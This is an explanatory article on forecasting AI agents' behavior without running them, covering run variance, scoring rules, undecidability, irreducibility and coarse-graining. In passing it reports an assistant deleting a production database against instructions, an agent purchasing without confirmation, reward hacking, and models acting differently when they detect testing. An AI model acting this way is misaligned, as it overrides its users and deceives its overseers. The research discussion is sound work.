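# Can an AI Agent's Long-Horizon Behavior Be Predicted Without Running It?

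## What it means to predict an agent without running it

An AI agent is a trained model, today nearly always a large language model, that acts in a loop. It receives an observation, chooses an action such as a command or a web search, receives the result, and continues until it finishes or uses up its budget. Some tasks take a few steps and others take hundreds. Predicting an agent's long-horizon behavior means forecasting what will happen over many steps, where early choices affect later ones, without running all of them.

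People disagree about whether anyone can predict an agent's long-horizon behavior without running it. One argument against it appeals to computational irreducibility. A process is computationally irreducible if nobody can find its later states with substantially less work than running it. Meanwhile, engineers publish programs that predict the result of a run when it is halfway through. These positions seem to conflict partly because people use "predict" for several quite different tasks.

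### Agents, runs and prefixes

"Agent" has no agreed definition. *Defining AI Agents* (Lassiter and Bent, 2026) quotes OpenAI's "systems that independently accomplish tasks on your behalf" alongside an Anthropic definition that stresses the model's control over its own process and tools. A more mechanical description is more useful for forecasting. *Identical Runs, Different Results* (Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka, 2026) describes a coding agent as a language model inside a harness (also called a scaffold), the program that controls what the model receives, which tools it can call and when the work continues. The same model in a different harness is a different agent, so a forecast for one may not hold for the other.

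Suppose a coding agent gets a bug report that an online shop shows the wrong delivery date to customers in some time zones. The agent searches the code, writes a script that reproduces the error, edits a function, runs the tests, finds that it has broken something else, repairs that, and submits its patch at step 100. Hidden tests then check whether the bug is gone. This whole execution is a run, or rollout. A prefix is the part of a run up to some step, so the prefix at step 20 is the first 20 actions and their results.

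Real runs look much like this. *EarlyEval* (Shi, Sun and colleagues, 2026) describes a 45-step run on a bug in which a function returned file paths with backslashes instead of forward slashes. By step 20 the agent had a script that reproduced the error, and at step 23 it made its only change to the source code, a single line. The remaining 22 steps were further testing. An observer who had the correct fix could have recorded a success at step 23 and skipped the rest of the run, about half its steps, but this would have been harder without the fix.

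If an agent is run twice on the same bug, the two runs will differ. One reason is sampling. At each step, a language model computes a probability for every possible next token (a word or piece of a word), and software uses those probabilities to draw one at random. A setting called temperature controls how random the draw is. At temperature 0, the software always takes the most probable token, but runs can still differ because rounding errors in the arithmetic vary with the hardware and with how the server groups requests. When two tokens are nearly tied, a rounding error can change which one is chosen.

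Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, measured how much agents' results vary between repeated runs, using 60,000 runs on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software issues with automated tests. Across ten repeats of the full benchmark, an agent's highest and lowest scores differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points, and setting the temperature to 0 did not remove the variation. Two runs at temperature 0 on a bug in the web framework Django produced the same first 93 tokens, then one continued "Let me search" and the other "Let me check". The first run looked inside a single file and inserted its patch in the wrong place, while the second searched the whole directory and fixed the bug.

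Tool results vary too, because a test can time out on a busy machine or a website can change from one day to the next. Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka point out that the provider of a hosted model can change the build, the load or the routing at any time. They ran six agent–model pairings 52 times each on one machine-learning task, and the typical spread between runs of a single pairing (0.0107 on their quality score) exceeded the spread between the six pairings' averages (0.0095). Differences between runs can be far larger. On one expense-reimbursement task in *SaaS-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of office work in real business software, a Qwen model scored 0.80 on one attempt and 0.10 on another.

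So the best possible forecast of a run is usually a probability. Raghu, Pandey and Pandey (2026), in *Proper Scoring Rules for Agentic Uncertainty Quantification*, give that probability an exact meaning. Write Y = 1 for success and H_t for everything in the prefix at step t. The target is then

q_t = P(Y = 1 | H_t),

which is the share of successes one would get by restarting the agent many times from that same prefix and letting it finish. The number moves as the run unfolds. For the delivery-date bug it might start at 0.6, climb to 0.8 once the agent reproduces the error, and drop to 0.3 after a careless edit.

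### Five questions about behavior

People who ask whether an agent is predictable may want any of five things.

Someone asking for a prediction may want the exact sequence of actions, including which command the agent will issue at step 37 and with what arguments. Predicting this is close to hopeless. Bjarnason and colleagues found that runs typically diverge within the first 1% of their length, so even a full run of the agent doesn't show what sequence the next run will follow. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, ran 15 models five times per task and found that repeated runs used a similar mix of action types in a different order. An auditor may need to predict only that mix.

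An operator may want to know how a single run will end, such as whether an attempt to fix the delivery-date bug, now at step 20, will pass the hidden tests. If the operator knew it would fail, they could stop the run or call in a person.

Or they may want a rate, meaning the share of runs in which the agent fixes this bug, or bugs of this kind. A rate can be easy to forecast while individual runs stay uncertain. If the agent fixes the bug in 60 of 100 runs, a forecast of 60% is exactly right, but someone who predicts success every time will be wrong 40 times. Conversely, a success rate near one half can hide many tasks whose outcome is hardly in doubt. METR, an organization that tests AI agents, reports an example in its running record, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. GPT-5 had a success rate near one half on tasks that take a human expert between 90 minutes and 3 hours,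 but it succeeded every time on about a third of them, failed every time on another third, and varied only on the rest. *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (Esfandyaridoulabi, Arkoh and colleagues, 2026) stresses that the two kinds of forecast serve different decisions. Knowing which tasks are hard helps to decide where to use computation, but only knowledge about a particular run helps to decide whether to interrupt it.

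Predicting whether a rare behavior ever occurs is a different problem. Suppose the coding agent deletes the shop's customer database once in 10,000 runs while cleaning up its test files. A thousand test runs would show no deletions about 90% of the time (0.9999^1,000 ≈ 0.905), but a million runs in use would produce about a hundred. No finite number of clean runs can establish that the agent never deletes the database, because that is a claim about every possible run.

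Finally, they may be asking about a model that does not exist yet, or about a setting in which nobody has observed the agent. A success rate measured on Python repositories may be little help in predicting how the agent will do on the shop's old accounting system. More runs on the Python repositories would make that rate more precise, but they would not reduce the difference between the two settings, which researchers call distribution shift.

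### Five degrees of not running it

"Without running it" can also be read strictly or loosely. In the strict sense, a forecaster studies only the model's weights, much as a programmer reads source code, and never gives the model any input. Most studies that read a model's internal activations don't meet this definition, because they need a run to read from. For instance, Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues cut recorded runs after 1, 3, 5 or 10 turns and replayed those prefixes through the model to obtain the activations.

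Under a looser reading, the forecaster can use information about the task and past results. For example, the forecaster can read the bug report, look at the repository, and check how this agent or similar ones did on comparable bugs. This requires no new steps from the agent, but it relies on earlier runs that cost money.

An even looser definition allows running the agent for only the first part of the task, as Shi and colleagues do. Their program scores the run after every step and stops it once success or failure looks sufficiently certain.

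One can also run a surrogate for the agent, its environment or both. A smaller model might try to fix the delivery-date bug in the agent's place, or the real agent might work in a simulated shop. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026), from OpenAI, describes a method that takes de-identified conversations with an earlier model, cuts each one off after a user's message, and has the unreleased model write the next reply. This is a mixed case because the new model does run, but only for a single turn, and no user receives the reply.

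The last option is to run the agent in full on other tasks and extrapolate. METR does this with over a hundred software tasks. It fits a curve that relates the agent's chance of success to the time a human expert needs, and uses it to estimate the agent's time horizon, the task length at which that chance is 50%. The same curve can be used to forecast the agent's chance of success on a task it has never attempted, provided the task resembles those in the suite and is not much longer. METR warns that its measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks.

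These degrees are separate from the five questions, and the claim that "agents are predictable" is vague until it specifies both a degree and a question. A program that reads a run's prefix is well suited to predicting that run's result, but it doesn't help a developer who wants to know about next year's model.

### The price of a forecast

A forecast is interesting only if it takes fewer resources than running the agent or avoids harm that running it would cause. A perfect simulation of all 100 steps that uses as much computation as the agent amounts to running the agent.

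Running agents is expensive and slow, so avoiding runs could save both money and time. According to figures that Shi and colleagues retrieved in June 2026, one pass of a frontier model over SWE-bench Verified cost $715 to $935, depending on the model, and one pass over a benchmark with image-based issues cost up to $2,270. A team that adjusts its agent may need dozens of passes. A METR evaluation includes six runs on each task, about 1,000 in all, and typically takes one to two weeks because infrastructure breaks and people have to check suspicious successes by hand.

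The forecaster has expenses too. Let F be the cost of building a predictor, c the cost of one forecast, R the cost of one run and N the number of runs it replaces. The predictor pays for itself when

F/N + c < R.

If the predictor needs a prefix of the run, the cost of that prefix goes on the left-hand side, so a prediction at step 90 of 100 saves little even if it is always right. For Shi and colleagues, c is tiny because their decision trees need well under a millisecond per step on one processor core. They rejected a language model as judge because its fees would have offset much of the savings. F is larger. They trained and tested on more than 21,000 runs with known outcomes, which were already available from earlier evaluations. For a new benchmark with no such archive, F would also include the cost of producing the runs.

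A forecast may be worth making even if it takes more resources than the run itself, because the run could cause harm. Rabanser and colleagues note that Replit's AI assistant deleted a production database against explicit instructions, and that OpenAI's Operator agent made a purchase without the user's confirmation.

### How to score a forecast

Suppose the agent tries five times to fix the delivery-date bug. Before it starts, three forecasters each state a probability of failure for every run. Runs A and B then fail, and runs C, D and E succeed.

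| Forecaster | A (failed) | B (failed) | C | D | E | AUROC | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful | 80% | 40% | 60% | 30% | 10% | 0.83 | 0.17 |
| Alarmist | 98% | 94% | 96% | 93% | 91% | 0.83 | 0.52 |
| Constant | 40% | 40% | 40% | 40% | 40% | 0.50 | 0.24 |

AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the chance that a predictor rates a random failed run as riskier than a random successful one, with ties counting half. Two failures and three successes make six pairs. The careful forecaster ranks A above all three successes and B above D and E, but B below C, so it gets five of the six pairs right, for an AUROC of 0.83. A perfect ranking scores 1.0 and guessing scores 0.5. The constant forecaster also scores 0.5, because all its pairs are ties.

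A high AUROC does not always reflect skill at predicting an agent's behavior. *Last Step Matters* (2026) reports a mean AUROC of 0.85 for agents' own stated confidence, but this is measured at the final step, when stopping the run would save nothing. And when an evaluator pools runs from many tasks, a predictor can score well just by telling hard tasks from easy ones.

AUROC also doesn't depend on the size of the forecast probabilities, only on their order. The alarmist forecaster ranks the runs in the same order as the careful one and gets the same 0.83, but anyone who used its forecasts to stop runs at a 90% risk of failure would stop all five. The alarmist is poorly calibrated. When a calibrated forecaster gives runs an 80% chance of failure, about 80% of them fail. Raghu and colleagues emphasize that calibration alone is not enough. The constant forecaster is perfectly calibrated here,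 since two runs in five did fail, but it is useless for choosing which run to stop. The Brier score reflects both faults. It is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 for failure, 0 for success), and lower is better.

Forecasts of small rates need a different measure of error. For a predicted rate r₁ and an observed rate r₂, Williams and colleagues define the error as the larger of r₁/r₂ and r₂/r₁. They predicted that GPT-5.4 would show a behavior they call calculator hacking, a form of reward hacking (collecting credit by a trick instead of doing the task), in 1.7 of every 100,000 responses. The observed rate was 35.2 per 100,000. The difference is only about 0.03 percentage points, but the observed rate is about 21 times the predicted one. At ten million responses a day, that would mean 3,520 incidents instead of the predicted 170.

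### Why evaluators need forecasts before release

A developer has to decide whether to release a model before seeing how it behaves with users. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a model used across many sectors is very hard to test comprehensively beforehand, and fixing it afterwards disrupts operations. Several companies have published safety frameworks with "if-then" commitments to add safeguards or withhold a model if it reaches a stated capability threshold. To be able to withhold a model, they need to know whether it has reached the threshold before they release it.

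Ordinary safety tests were not designed to measure how often an agent misbehaves in use. Williams and colleagues list three weaknesses. Test suites may miss many of the uses that provoke misbehavior. Their prompts are often deliberately difficult or adversarial, so the rate of bad responses in the test differs from the rate in ordinary use. Models also sometimes detect that they are being tested (evaluation awareness) and then act differently. Running the coding agent on a thousand staged bugs can show an evaluator a good deal about how it handles staged bugs, but the shop wants to know what it will do with the shop's own code and customer database, over far more runs than anyone will stage.

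## Arguments that a program's behavior cannot be known in advance

In 1936 Alan Turing proved that no general method can tell whether a program will stop. Several writers have since applied that result, and later ones like it, to AI. Their arguments bear on whether an evaluator could study the coding agent's weights and harness and conclude that it will never delete the shop's customer database. Some of the arguments hold even if the forecaster has unlimited time. According to others, a forecaster can find the answer, but finding it may take as much work as running the agent.

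### The halting problem and Rice's theorem

The halting problem is to tell from a program's code and input whether it will eventually stop or run forever. If the program stops, running it long enough will confirm this, but seeing that it is still running after an hour doesn't show whether it will stop later.

Suppose somebody has written a checker D that always finishes and is always right. D(p, x) returns "halts" if program p stops on input x, and "loops" if it doesn't. A programmer can then use D to write another program, G, which takes the code of some program p as its input:

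1. Compute D(p, p), the prediction for p when its input is its own code.
2. If the answer is "halts", loop forever.
3. If the answer is "loops", stop.

When G runs on its own code, it loops if D(G, G) returns "halts" and stops if D(G, G) returns "loops". D is wrong either way, so no such checker exists.

In 1953 Henry Rice extended this to nearly every question about what programs do. Gumbau Mezquita (2026) applies Rice's theorem to AI alignment in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*. If some program behaviors are classed as safe and the rest as unsafe, with at least one of each, then no algorithm can tell, for every program, whether its behavior is safe.

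To prove this, suppose that doing nothing is safe, and let q be an unsafe program. For any program M and input w, we can write a program that silently runs M on w and, if M stops, then behaves like q. This program is unsafe exactly when M stops on w, so a perfect safety checker would solve the halting problem. (If doing nothing is unsafe, the same proof works with a safe q.) The theorem applies only to properties of a program's behavior. Other properties, which evaluators seldom care about, can be easy to check, such as whether the code contains more than 100 instructions.

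### From halting to harm

Alfonseca and colleagues applied this reasoning to dangerous AI in *Superintelligence cannot be contained* (2016). They imagine a function, Harm(R, D), that decides whether running program R on data D will harm humans. They also describe a program, HaltHarm, that runs a Turing machine (the standard mathematical model of a computer) on some input and harms humans if the machine halts. Harm cannot exist, because applying it to HaltHarm would solve the halting problem, which no program can do.

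They then conclude that no algorithm can solve the problem of containing a superintelligence. *On Controllability of AI* (2020) objects that they prove this only for arbitrary programs. Containment in the ordinary sense is also easier than their conclusion suggests, because a gatekeeper can contain every program by refusing to run any. The difficulty arises when the gatekeeper must also run every harmless program.

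Pérez-Acle (2026), in *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program*, works out how much such a gatekeeper can do. An AI assistant submits programs, and the gatekeeper may read the code and run it for any length of time. For a rule such as "never delete the database", the gatekeeper can confirm any violation by running the program. If the program deletes the database at step 4,012, then 4,012 steps are enough. But no procedure can confirm every safe program without also passing some unsafe ones, even if it is allowed to run forever on the unsafe ones. Such a procedure would have to confirm that "run program M, then delete the database" is safe whenever M never stops. Running M alongside the procedure would reveal the cases where M does stop, so the two together would solve the halting problem.

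A finite record can't settle whether a program follows some other rules, such as "every customer eventually gets an answer". The record covers only finitely many customers, so it can't establish that the program complies. It can't establish a violation either, since a customer who is still waiting may yet get an answer.

Even ordinary-looking programs can be hard cases. One of Pérez-Acle's programs goes through the even numbers from 4 upward and performs the forbidden operation if it finds one that is not the sum of two primes. It is safe exactly when Goldbach's conjecture is true, so certifying it would require proving the conjecture. It passed all the tests, which ran for up to a million steps. A similar program, built on the false conjecture that every square is below one million, failed at step 1,001.

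These theorems rule out a single procedure that is right about every program. The survey *Impossibility Results in AI* (Brcic and Yampolskiy, 2021) concludes that results of this type deny 100% guarantees. That is a little too strong for individual programs, because people routinely prove things about particular programs. For example, the Linux kernel has a verifier that admits small extension programs, called eBPF programs, only if it can prove them safe. This is compatible with the theorems because the verifier also rejects some safe programs. The share of safe programs rejected this way depends on how crude the test is. Pérez-Acle tried the crudest test, which admits only machines that contain no forbidden operation, on every possible machine with a few states. It admitted 71.9% of the safe machines with three states but only 47.3% of those with five.

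Hard cases also seem to be rare among programs not designed to be hard. Pérez-Acle generated 2.2 million random programs of 4 to 24 instructions, of which about 1.6% were unsafe. Of the unsafe programs with 24 instructions, an 8-step test missed 30.2% and a 32-step test missed 0.2%. Tests of 128 steps or more missed no unsafe programs of any length. These rates don't carry over to the code that an AI agent writes, because that code isn't random. Still, a short test can answer a question correctly nearly every time even if the question is undecidable in general.

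### Computational irreducibility

The halting problem is about what happens over unlimited time, but someone who only wants to know what a program does at step 1,000 can run it for 1,000 steps. Stephen Wolfram, a physicist and software developer, argues that for many systems there is no quicker way to find out.

A standard example is Rule 30, which Wolfram came across in the early 1980s while running every simple program of a certain kind. It is a row of cells, each 0 or 1. A cell's next value is 1 if its left neighbor is 1, or if at least one of the cell itself and its right neighbor is 1, but not if both of these hold. Starting from a single 1, the rows are:

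1, 111, 11001, 1101111, 110010001, ...

Under a rule that makes a cell 1 whenever it or either neighbor is 1, a single 1 grows into 111, then 11111, and so on. Row t is 2t + 1 ones, so anyone can write down row 1,000 without computing the rows before it. By contrast, the direct way to get row 1,000 of Rule 30 is to compute all the earlier rows, which takes about a million cell updates.

Wolfram's *Can AI Solve Science?* gives a general reason to expect such cases. His Principle of Computational Equivalence holds that the computations of anyone trying to predict a system are at most as sophisticated as the system's own. If so, neither a person nor an AI can systematically find the outcome in fewer steps than the system takes. This argument is weaker than the diagonal proof because Wolfram proposes the principle as a general claim about nature and doesn't derive it from anything more certain.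 He also holds that every irreducible system has infinitely many "pockets of computational reducibility", which are aspects that a forecaster can work out with limited effort.

Wolfram tested whether a neural network could find such pockets. He trained a network with 59 layers and about 800,000 parameters on 32 million examples of a cellular automaton (a system of cells like Rule 30). The network received the first half of each pattern and had to predict the second. It was usually right where the pattern was simple. Elsewhere it was often roughly right but wrong in the details, and small errors grew as the pattern went on. This result is expected if the automaton is irreducible, but the failure of one small network can't show that no shortcut exists.

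*The limited upside of interpretability*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, applies the idea to AI agents. It cites ecologists who argue that many ecosystems are computationally irreducible because they contain so many interacting parts and keep producing new situations. An advanced AI agent in a rich environment plausibly has the same features. If so, the most efficient way to find out what the agent will do in an environment is to run it in that exact environment, and studying the network's internal circuits is no shortcut. According to the essay, simplified models can still make reliable predictions, but only of limited scope.

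Readers replied that many predictions are still possible. One pointed to AlphaZero, a game-playing program. Nobody can predict its next move without running it, but someone who knows roughly how it works can predict that it will win. Another noted that people make many useful predictions about each other from their goals and habits, even though brains are at least as complicated as ecosystems. A third objected that the word "irreducible" implies a system either can or can't be predicted, when the difficulty is a matter of degree.

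That last objection matters most to an evaluator. The essay draws an analogy with ecosystems but does not measure how much work it takes to forecast an agent's behavior. Even if the exact sequence of an agent's commands were irreducible, the result of its tests might not be. Forecasters in many fields predict averages well while missing the details.

### Yampolskiy's argument from intelligence

*Unpredictability of AI* (Yampolskiy, 2019) cites both Rice and Wolfram but offers a separate proof that nobody can precisely and consistently predict the actions of a smarter-than-human system. If a person could accurately predict a superintelligence's decisions, that person could make the same decisions, and so would be as smart as the superintelligence. But a superintelligence is by definition smarter than any person, so no person can accurately predict its decisions.

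The proof depends heavily on that definition. In their own survey, Brcic and Yampolskiy list the proof as not fully rigorous and question what "superhuman" means. The proof also applies only to a person who can predict everything. Correctly predicting that the coding agent will leave the customer database alone doesn't show that a person could fix the shop's bugs as well as the agent can. Nor does the proof rule out prediction by a forecaster who uses another AI system or a copy of the same one.

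Yampolskiy accepts much of this. He allows that statistical prediction can do better than chance, and gives the example of IBM's chess computer Deep Blue. Its developers did not know which move it would choose, but they knew it would try to win. His remaining claim is about exact actions, which are hard to predict even for ordinary agents, since two runs of an agent on the same bug usually diverge almost at once.

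### The cost of predicting a run with a step limit

Real agents run on limited budgets. If a harness stops every run after T steps, it is decidable whether the agent deletes the database within that limit, because one can run the agent for T steps and check. The remaining question is whether a forecaster can always find the answer faster than by running the agent.

The time hierarchy theorem, proved in the 1960s, shows that no general method can predict every program's behavior in far fewer steps than running the program takes. With sufficiently more time, computers can solve problems that they cannot solve with less. For example, some problems can be solved in about n³ steps on an input of length n, but not in n² steps.

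Pérez-Acle adapts its proof to the gatekeeper. Let D be a checker that is always right about whether a program will delete the database within T steps. Build a program that contains its own code and the number T, and that does the following:

1. Run D on this program's own code with limit T.
2. If D returns "no deletion", delete the database.
3. If D returns "deletion", do nothing.

If D finishes early enough for the program to act within its T steps, D is wrong. An always-correct checker must therefore be slow on this program. On an ordinary model of a computer, its running time t satisfies

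t ≥ T/c − O(log T),

where c is a constant that depends on the checker and O(log T) is a term that grows no faster than a multiple of the logarithm of T. The program itself can be short. Writing down a limit of one million takes only 20 bits, but the checker's work grows in proportion to the million.

Pérez-Acle also built these programs and ran them against eight checkers, with limits from 8 to 1,024 steps. Only the checker that simulated the entire budget was right every time. One that simulated half the budget was wrong every time, because the program written against it waited until just after the halfway point.

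The halting problem concerns machines with unlimited memory. Real computers have finite memory, which makes their behavior decidable but does not make it practical to decide. A deterministic machine with m bits of memory has 2^m possible states, so if it has done no harm after 2^m steps, it has repeated a state and will never do harm. With only 300 bits, 2^m is about 2 × 10^90 steps.

The theorem still allows smaller savings, because the constant c means that a checker could be several times faster than the run. A checker may also be much faster if it is allowed to answer "don't know" or to be wrong occasionally. The bound applies to the worst program and may not hold for the average one.

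### Whether a language model can be that hard to predict

These proofs use programs built to defeat a predictor, which leaves open whether a trained language model could behave like such a program. Nearly all language models are transformers, networks that pass each token through a fixed number of layers, so they can perform only a limited number of operations in sequence to produce each token. *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2024) proves that a transformer of fixed depth and precision that answers immediately can solve only problems solvable by circuits whose depth does not grow with the input.

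A transformer can compute more when it writes intermediate steps, as agents do. Each new token becomes part of the next input, so the model can use its own text as working memory. Li and colleagues prove that with T intermediate tokens, a transformer can solve any problem that a circuit of T logic gates can solve. A Turing machine that runs for t steps fits into a circuit of about t log t gates, so a transformer can reproduce its computation with roughly that many tokens.

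The time hierarchy theorem limits how quickly anyone can predict the final answers of some transformers. *Let Me Think!* (Mirtaheri, Edelman and colleagues, 2025) uses an earlier result that transformers with long enough chains of intermediate steps can carry out any polynomial-time algorithm, meaning one whose number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the input length. By the time hierarchy theorem, some problems can be solved in n³ steps but not in n², and a transformer can therefore solve such a problem. A method that always predicted that transformer's final answer in n² steps would also solve the problem in n² steps, which is impossible.

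These statements are about what some setting of the weights can do, and they don't show that training produces such weights. However, Li and colleagues trained small transformers on tasks that researchers believe are serial, such as composing a long list of permutations. The models learned these tasks when they used intermediate steps, but shallow models failed without them.

The argument is simpler for an agent that can execute code. Someone can file a bug report asking the agent to run an attached script and drop a database table if the script prints 1. If the agent complies, predicting whether it drops the table is at least as hard as predicting whether the script prints 1.

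### Whether more processors would help

A forecaster with many processors might finish sooner without doing less work. Adding 1,024 numbers one at a time takes 1,023 additions, but a parallel computer can add them in pairs, then add the pair sums in pairs, and so on, finishing in 10 rounds. P is the class of problems that an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time, and NC is the class of problems that a polynomial number of processors can solve in a time that grows only like a power of the logarithm of the input length.

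Every problem in NC is also in P. Nobody has shown whether the reverse holds, and the P-complete problems are the best candidates for problems with no fast parallel method. A problem in P is P-complete if a fast parallel translation can turn every other problem in P into it. A fast parallel method for one P-complete problem would therefore give one for every problem in P. The standard example is the circuit value problem, which asks for the output of a given circuit of AND, OR and NOT gates on given inputs. The obvious method works through the gates in order, since a gate's input may be the output of an earlier gate.

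If P and NC differ, there are long computations that extra processors can't greatly shorten. *The Serial Scaling Hypothesis* (Liu, Preechakul and colleagues, 2025) argues that mathematical reasoning, physical simulation and sequential decision-making all include such inherently serial problems. An agent's work is sequential decision-making, but the argument does not imply that a particular bug fix is inherently serial.

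Mirtaheri and colleagues describe a problem in which doing half the work gives an answer no better than guessing. A graph consists of two separate paths of length 100, with the labels of the points shuffled. Given one end of a path, the solver must say which of two other endpoints lies on the same path, and it can learn about the graph only by looking up a point's neighbors. With 99 lookups it can always answer correctly, but with 49 or fewer it is right exactly half the time. In their experiments with reasoning models, majority votes over many short attempts could not make up for chains of thought that were too short. This limit applies to short attempts, not to parallel computing in general, because ordinary parallel algorithms solve connectivity problems quickly.

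P versus NC appears to still be open, though complexity theory changed a great deal in the autumn of 2026. The complexity theorist Scott Aaronson (2026) reports on his blog, in *Archive for the ‘Complexity’ Category*, that an OpenAI model refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a widely used conjecture that no algorithm can solve 3SAT, a basic logic problem, substantially faster than exponential time. Fortnow and Gasarch (2026) called the refutation that week's big news on their blog, *Computational Complexity*. An Anthropic model supplied the main idea for an algorithm that finds whether three of n numbers add up to zero in about n^1.9992 steps. Researchers had conjectured that nothing much better than n² was possible.

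Other results went the opposite way. In *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*, Aaronson (2026) reports that Anthropic and OpenAI released proofs of the conjecture VP ≠ VNP on November 23. The proofs establish that the permanent, a quantity computed from a table of numbers, has no efficient circuit of additions and multiplications. Neither blog reports an answer to P versus NC.

Some shortcuts that were believed impossible have been found, but the improvement can be tiny. For a million numbers, going from n² to n^1.9992 reduces the step count by about 1%, ignoring constant factors. Such discoveries cannot overturn the time hierarchy theorem, because it does not depend on an unproved conjecture. A proof that P equals NC would make forecasts faster by dividing the work among many processors, but it would not reduce the total computation.

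### Which premises a real coding agent meets

To apply any of these results to the shop's agent, one has to check its premises against the way the agent actually runs.

| Premise | Where it matters | Does the shop's agent meet it? |
|---|---|---|
| It can run any program | All the formal results | Yes, if it has a Python interpreter |
| Its runs have no fixed limit | Halting problem, Rice's theorem | Usually not, unless it can leave jobs running or start new runs |
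| The question is about behavior | Rice's theorem | Yes, for "never deletes the database" |
| The forecast must be right for every input | All the formal results | Not for a success rate, but nearly so when attackers choose the inputs |

Results about all programs can also apply to a single trained network, because people can give an agent with an interpreter any script to run. Suppose such an agent does what bug reports ask and its runs have no time limit. Then no procedure can determine, for every possible bug report, whether the agent would eventually delete the database. With a time limit, such a procedure exists, but it can't always be much faster than running the agent.

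Ordinary customers don't write bug reports that encode the Goldbach conjecture, but an attacker has good reason to write a script that behaves well for as long as the tests last. Such a script need not involve any deep mathematics, because it can just wait until the tests end before misbehaving.

The agent's overall success rate can still be estimated from a sample of runs. Suppose the shop expects a million bug reports and the evaluator runs the agent on 1,000 of them, drawn at random. The share it fixes in the sample will usually be within about 3 percentage points of the share it would fix overall. This holds even if every run is irreducible, and the evaluator doesn't have to run the agent on the other 999,000 reports. No theorem in this area rules out such an estimate, because it doesn't predict the outcome for each report.

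Self-modification brings back some of the difficulty of prediction. Gumbau Mezquita proves that no algorithm can determine in general whether a safety property that holds now will still hold after a system next modifies itself. Most deployed agents keep their weights fixed, but some edit their own instructions or stored notes between runs. After such an edit, the agent differs somewhat from the one an evaluator tested.

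An operator can also reduce the need for prediction by changing the system. A harness can block a command that deletes the database, whatever led the agent to issue it. Pérez-Acle suggests rewriting rules so that a finite record can show compliance. For example, an observer can confirm that an agent followed the rule "make a backup before the first write", but not the rule "never lose data". Both remedies require someone to name the dangerous operation beforehand, which is easy for a database deletion but much harder for harm in general.

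## Predicting averages and large-scale patterns when details are unpredictable

Even if nobody can find the exact state of a process without running it, its averages and large-scale patterns may be much easier to calculate. Physicists have looked for simple large-scale rules in complicated cellular automata, and AI safety researchers have calculated a neural network's average output without running the network. Both projects had some success on systems much simpler than an agent.

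### Coarse-graining a cellular automaton

Coarse-graining means describing a system by a few summary quantities and dropping the details. For example, an engineer can describe a gas by its pressure and temperature and ignore the molecules. In *On computational irreducibility and the predictability of complex physical systems* (2004), Israeli and Goldenfeld asked whether this works for systems that are irreducible in detail. They gave a fuller account in *Coarse-graining of cellular automata, emergence, and the predictability of complex systems* (2006). They tested the 256 "elementary" rules, including Rule 30, under which a cell's next value depends only on itself and its two neighbors.

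They cut the row into blocks of N cells and choose a projection P, which replaces each block with one symbol. Several different blocks get the same symbol, so P discards information. They then look for a coarse rule B that works on the symbols alone. Write A^N(x) for the row that the original rule A produces from row x after N steps. The condition is

P(A^N(x)) = B(P(x)) for every starting row x.

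In words, evolving and then coarse-graining must give the same result as coarse-graining and then evolving. If this holds for one coarse step, it holds for any number of them, so a forecaster who wants only the symbols never has to run A.

Under Rule 146, for example, a cell becomes 1 if the three cells centered on it are 111, 100 or 001, and otherwise becomes 0. The resulting patterns look random. A map P replaces each block of three cells with a single cell, which is 1 if the block is 111 and 0 otherwise.

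A block becomes 111 only if the five cells that determine it were 11111 one step earlier. If the first of the three new 1s came from 100, the next overlapping group of three cells would start with 00, so it would have to be 001. The group after that would start with 01, and no such group produces a 1. If the first 1 came from 001, the second group would already start with 01. All three 1s must therefore have come from 111. Applying this argument over three steps shows that the block and both its neighbors must have been all 1s. A coarse cell is therefore 1 at the next coarse step exactly when it and its two neighbors are 1 now, which is Rule 128.

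Rule 128 can be predicted without simulating each step, because a coarse cell is 1 after t coarse steps exactly when it and the t cells on each side of it were all 1 at the start. A forecaster can therefore tell whether a given block of Rule 146 will be 111 at step 3,000 by checking whether 2,001 starting blocks are all 111. Direct simulation would take about nine million cell updates.

The shortcut works because P discards so much detail. Replacing one block that projects to 0 with another in the starting row leaves the coarse forecast the same, although the exact pattern may change over an ever wider region. In a random starting row, an eighth of the blocks are 111, so the chance that a coarse cell is 1 falls to 1 in 512 after one coarse step and 1 in 32,768 after two. The forecast is then almost always 0 and contains almost nothing about the random-looking pattern that made Rule 146 seem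 hard to predict.

### What happened to the other rules

Israeli and Goldenfeld coarse-grained 240 of the 256 rules, including many with complicated behavior. The 16 they could not coarse-grain were Rule 30, which is Wolfram's standard example of irreducibility, Rules 45, 106 and 154, and the symmetric versions of these four. They suspect that they lacked computing power. Blocks of four cells can be projected onto two symbols in 65,534 ways, not counting the two that give every block the same symbol, and blocks of five can be projected in more than four billion.

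Rule 110 can carry out any computation that a computer can, so some questions about its future are undecidable. Israeli and Goldenfeld could still reduce the 64 possible blocks of six cells to 63 symbols, and with blocks of twelve they could eliminate 1,131 of the 4,096 possible blocks. These projections merge only blocks whose differences have no effect on what happens later. The coarse rule can therefore do everything that Rule 110 can, and some questions about its future are also undecidable, so finding a coarse description doesn't by itself make a system predictable.

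They also found a coarse version of Rule 110 that is completely predictable. In Rule 110, the sequence 01010 can appear only in the starting row. If P replaces 01010 with 1 and every other block of five with 0, all the coarse cells are 0 from the first coarse step onward. A short check of the rule proves this forecast for the entire future of an undecidable system. The result resembles the guarantees that the Linux kernel's verifier gives for particular programs, but it has little practical use because few people need to know whether 01010 appears.

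Israeli and Goldenfeld's strongest example is a 14-symbol automaton that Albert and Culik designed to imitate any other cellular automaton. The design leaves part of the rule undefined, and Israeli and Goldenfeld chose to have cells keep their values in those cases. The automaton then has a coarse version with four symbols, in which cells never change value.

| Original rule | Block size | Coarse rule | What a forecaster can still follow |
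|---|---|---|---|
| 146 | 3 | Rule 128 | Solid runs of 1s and how they shrink |
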